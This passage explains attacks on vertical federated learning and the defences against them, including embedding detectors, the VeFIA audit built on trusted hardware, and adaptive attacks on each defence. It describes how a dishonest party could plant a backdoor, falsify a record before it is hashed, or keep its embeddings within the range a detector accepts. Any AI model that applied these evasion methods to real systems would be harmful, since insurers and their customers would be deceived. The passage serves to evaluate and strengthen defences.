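Huang then tampered with half of the inferences and ran three existing detectors. VFLIP caught between 28% and 34% of the false embeddings, depending on the dataset. Only 50% to 56% of the embeddings it flagged were false, about what random flagging would give. The other two detectors, VFedAD and P-GAN, did no better overall.

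This is good evidence that an insurer with one partner shouldn't rely on detectors of unusual embeddings. It is weaker evidence about systems with many parties, because VFLIP assumes that fewer than half of the parties are malicious, and in this test half of them were. The test also measured only detection, so we don't know whether purification would have restored some of the predictions. VeFIT only aims to cause wrong predictions, and a firm that wants "low risk" for one accomplice may need a larger change, which would be easier to notice.

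### Auditing the computation

Even if a false embedding can look normal, the insurer can check whether the firm computed it correctly. Huang's audit framework, VeFIA, does this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The insurer can remotely verify which program is running inside it.

The sealed area sits on the wearables firm's own machine but computes slowly. VeFIA therefore splits the firm's bottom model. The first layers run in the sealed area, and the remaining layers run on the servers of a coordinator, an outside company that relays messages between the parties. The audit works as follows:

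1. Before the parties match their customers, the sealed area computes a hash of the firm's dataset. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. After training, the insurer tests the accuracy of the model in the sealed area on samples that it selects in secret. If the accuracy is good enough, the sealed area stores a hash of the model too.
3. At inference, the firm computes all N embeddings on its ordinary, faster hardware.
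4. Meanwhile, the insurer secretly sends the identifiers of a random share W of these customers to the sealed area, which checks both hashes and recomputes their embeddings with the coordinator's help.
5. The insurer compares the two versions. If any pair differs, it knows that the firm did not run the agreed computation, and it can stop the service and reclaim its fee.

The firm does not know which customers the insurer will check. If it tampers with a share K of the embeddings, the probability that the insurer catches at least one is

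1 − C(N − KN, WN) / C(N, WN)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every audited customer happens to be one with whom the firm did not tamper.

Huang sets W so that the audits finish when the ordinary computation does and nobody has to wait. The table shows the resulting share audited, and the share of inferences the firm must tamper with for the insurer to catch it with 99.99% probability.

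| Dataset | Inferences | Share audited | Tampering needed, by the formula | Tampering needed, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Credit card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | 0.011% | 0.010% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | 11.69% | 10.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 16.15% | 11.21% |

The headline threshold of 5.4% is the average of the last column and doesn't match any of the four systems. Tables of customer records need small, fast models, so the insurer can audit at least a third of inferences on them. Image models run so slowly in the sealed area that the insurer can audit only about one inference in 250.

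The measured thresholds also look optimistic. The insurer audits 0.35% of 15,000 inferences, or about 52. If the firm tampers with 11.21% of the 15,000, the formula gives a chance of about one in 500 that all 52 are genuine, not one in 10,000. The formula's thresholds are therefore safer to use.

If a firm cheats only once, the chance of detection is W. An insurer that audits a third of its applicants would catch a single false embedding one time in three, and would catch at least one of five about 87% of the time. That risk could be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose. In an image system, a single false embedding would almost always go undetected.

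By Huang's figures, the audit adds only 0.56% overhead. The design also adds noise to what the coordinator receives, which makes the firm's data harder to reconstruct but lowers accuracy by only 0.51% on average. The design requires the firm to install suitable hardware and the coordinator not to collude with either side. Its threat model excludes attacks that extract secrets from the sealed area through physical side effects.

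VeFIA's great strength is that it can detect a false embedding that looks normal. An audit would catch even a genuine embedding replayed from another applicant, because the sealed area would compute a different embedding using the applicant's own record.

### What an audit cannot establish

A matching hash proves that the data have not changed since the sealed area first hashed them, but not that they were true to begin with. The wearables firm could write a false activity record for its accomplice before the parties match their customers, and the sealed area would then correctly compute an embedding from that false record.

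Huang argues that tampering at this stage would be self-defeating, because the firm does not yet know which samples will be used for training, and bad training data would lower accuracy until the insurer withdrew. This argument holds for large-scale tampering, but a firm that wants to help one person already knows who he is, and a single false record would not noticeably affect accuracy.

Real records also change daily as new customers join and trackers send new readings. The sealed area would have to hash each record when it arrives, and the firm could falsify the record just before then. Trackers that sign their own readings would move the check closer to the source, although an accomplice could still lend their tracker to someone fitter.

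The audit cannot find a backdoor either. VeFIA assumes that the firm trains honestly. It accepts the finished model if the model is accurate, and backdoored models usually are. If the firm trained its bottom model to respond to a pattern in the raw data, the sealed area would store that model's hash and run the model correctly every time.

### What adaptive tests would settle

Most published tests use an attacker that does not know about the defence. An adaptive attacker does know, and includes the defence in its search. Against a purifier P, it would solve

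min over h_adv of ℓ(f(P(h_adv, h_benign)), y_A)

which is the search for adversarial features from the first section, except that the embeddings pass through P before they reach the top model f.

Each of the other defences needs to be tested against a different adaptive attack. Against UBD, the attacker would plant triggers for two classes or poison most of one class. Against a detector, it would keep its embeddings within the range the detector accepts. Against VeFIA, it would falsify one record before the first hash, or train its bottom model to respond to a trigger in the raw data. Gradient noise needs to be tested against an attacker that trains honestly, alongside honest passive parties.

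Such tests would be most informative if run both on a system with many overlapping sensors and on one where two companies hold different information. If purification withstands the adaptive attacker only in the sensor system, its protection comes from redundancy, and companies with one or two partners would do better to pay for audits. If it fails in both, its earlier successes depended on attackers not knowing about the defense.

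The experimenters would also need to report accuracy on ordinary samples, accuracy on attacked samples and the false alarm rate, alongside the scores of a model that predicts the same class for every sample. On NUS-WIDE, that comparison would have shown that VFLIP's 50% attack success rate was a failure.
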